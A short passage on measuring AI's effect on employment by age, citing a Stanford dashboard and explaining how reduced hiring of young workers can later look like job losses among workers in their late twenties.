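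For other professions, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. Employment could fall among workers in their late twenties even if AI has not started to affect experienced staff, because people whom employers did not hire at 23 will be missing from the same occupations at 27. Data on hiring and departures within each age group would show whether a fall came from less hiring in earlier years or from AI's effect on experienced staff.
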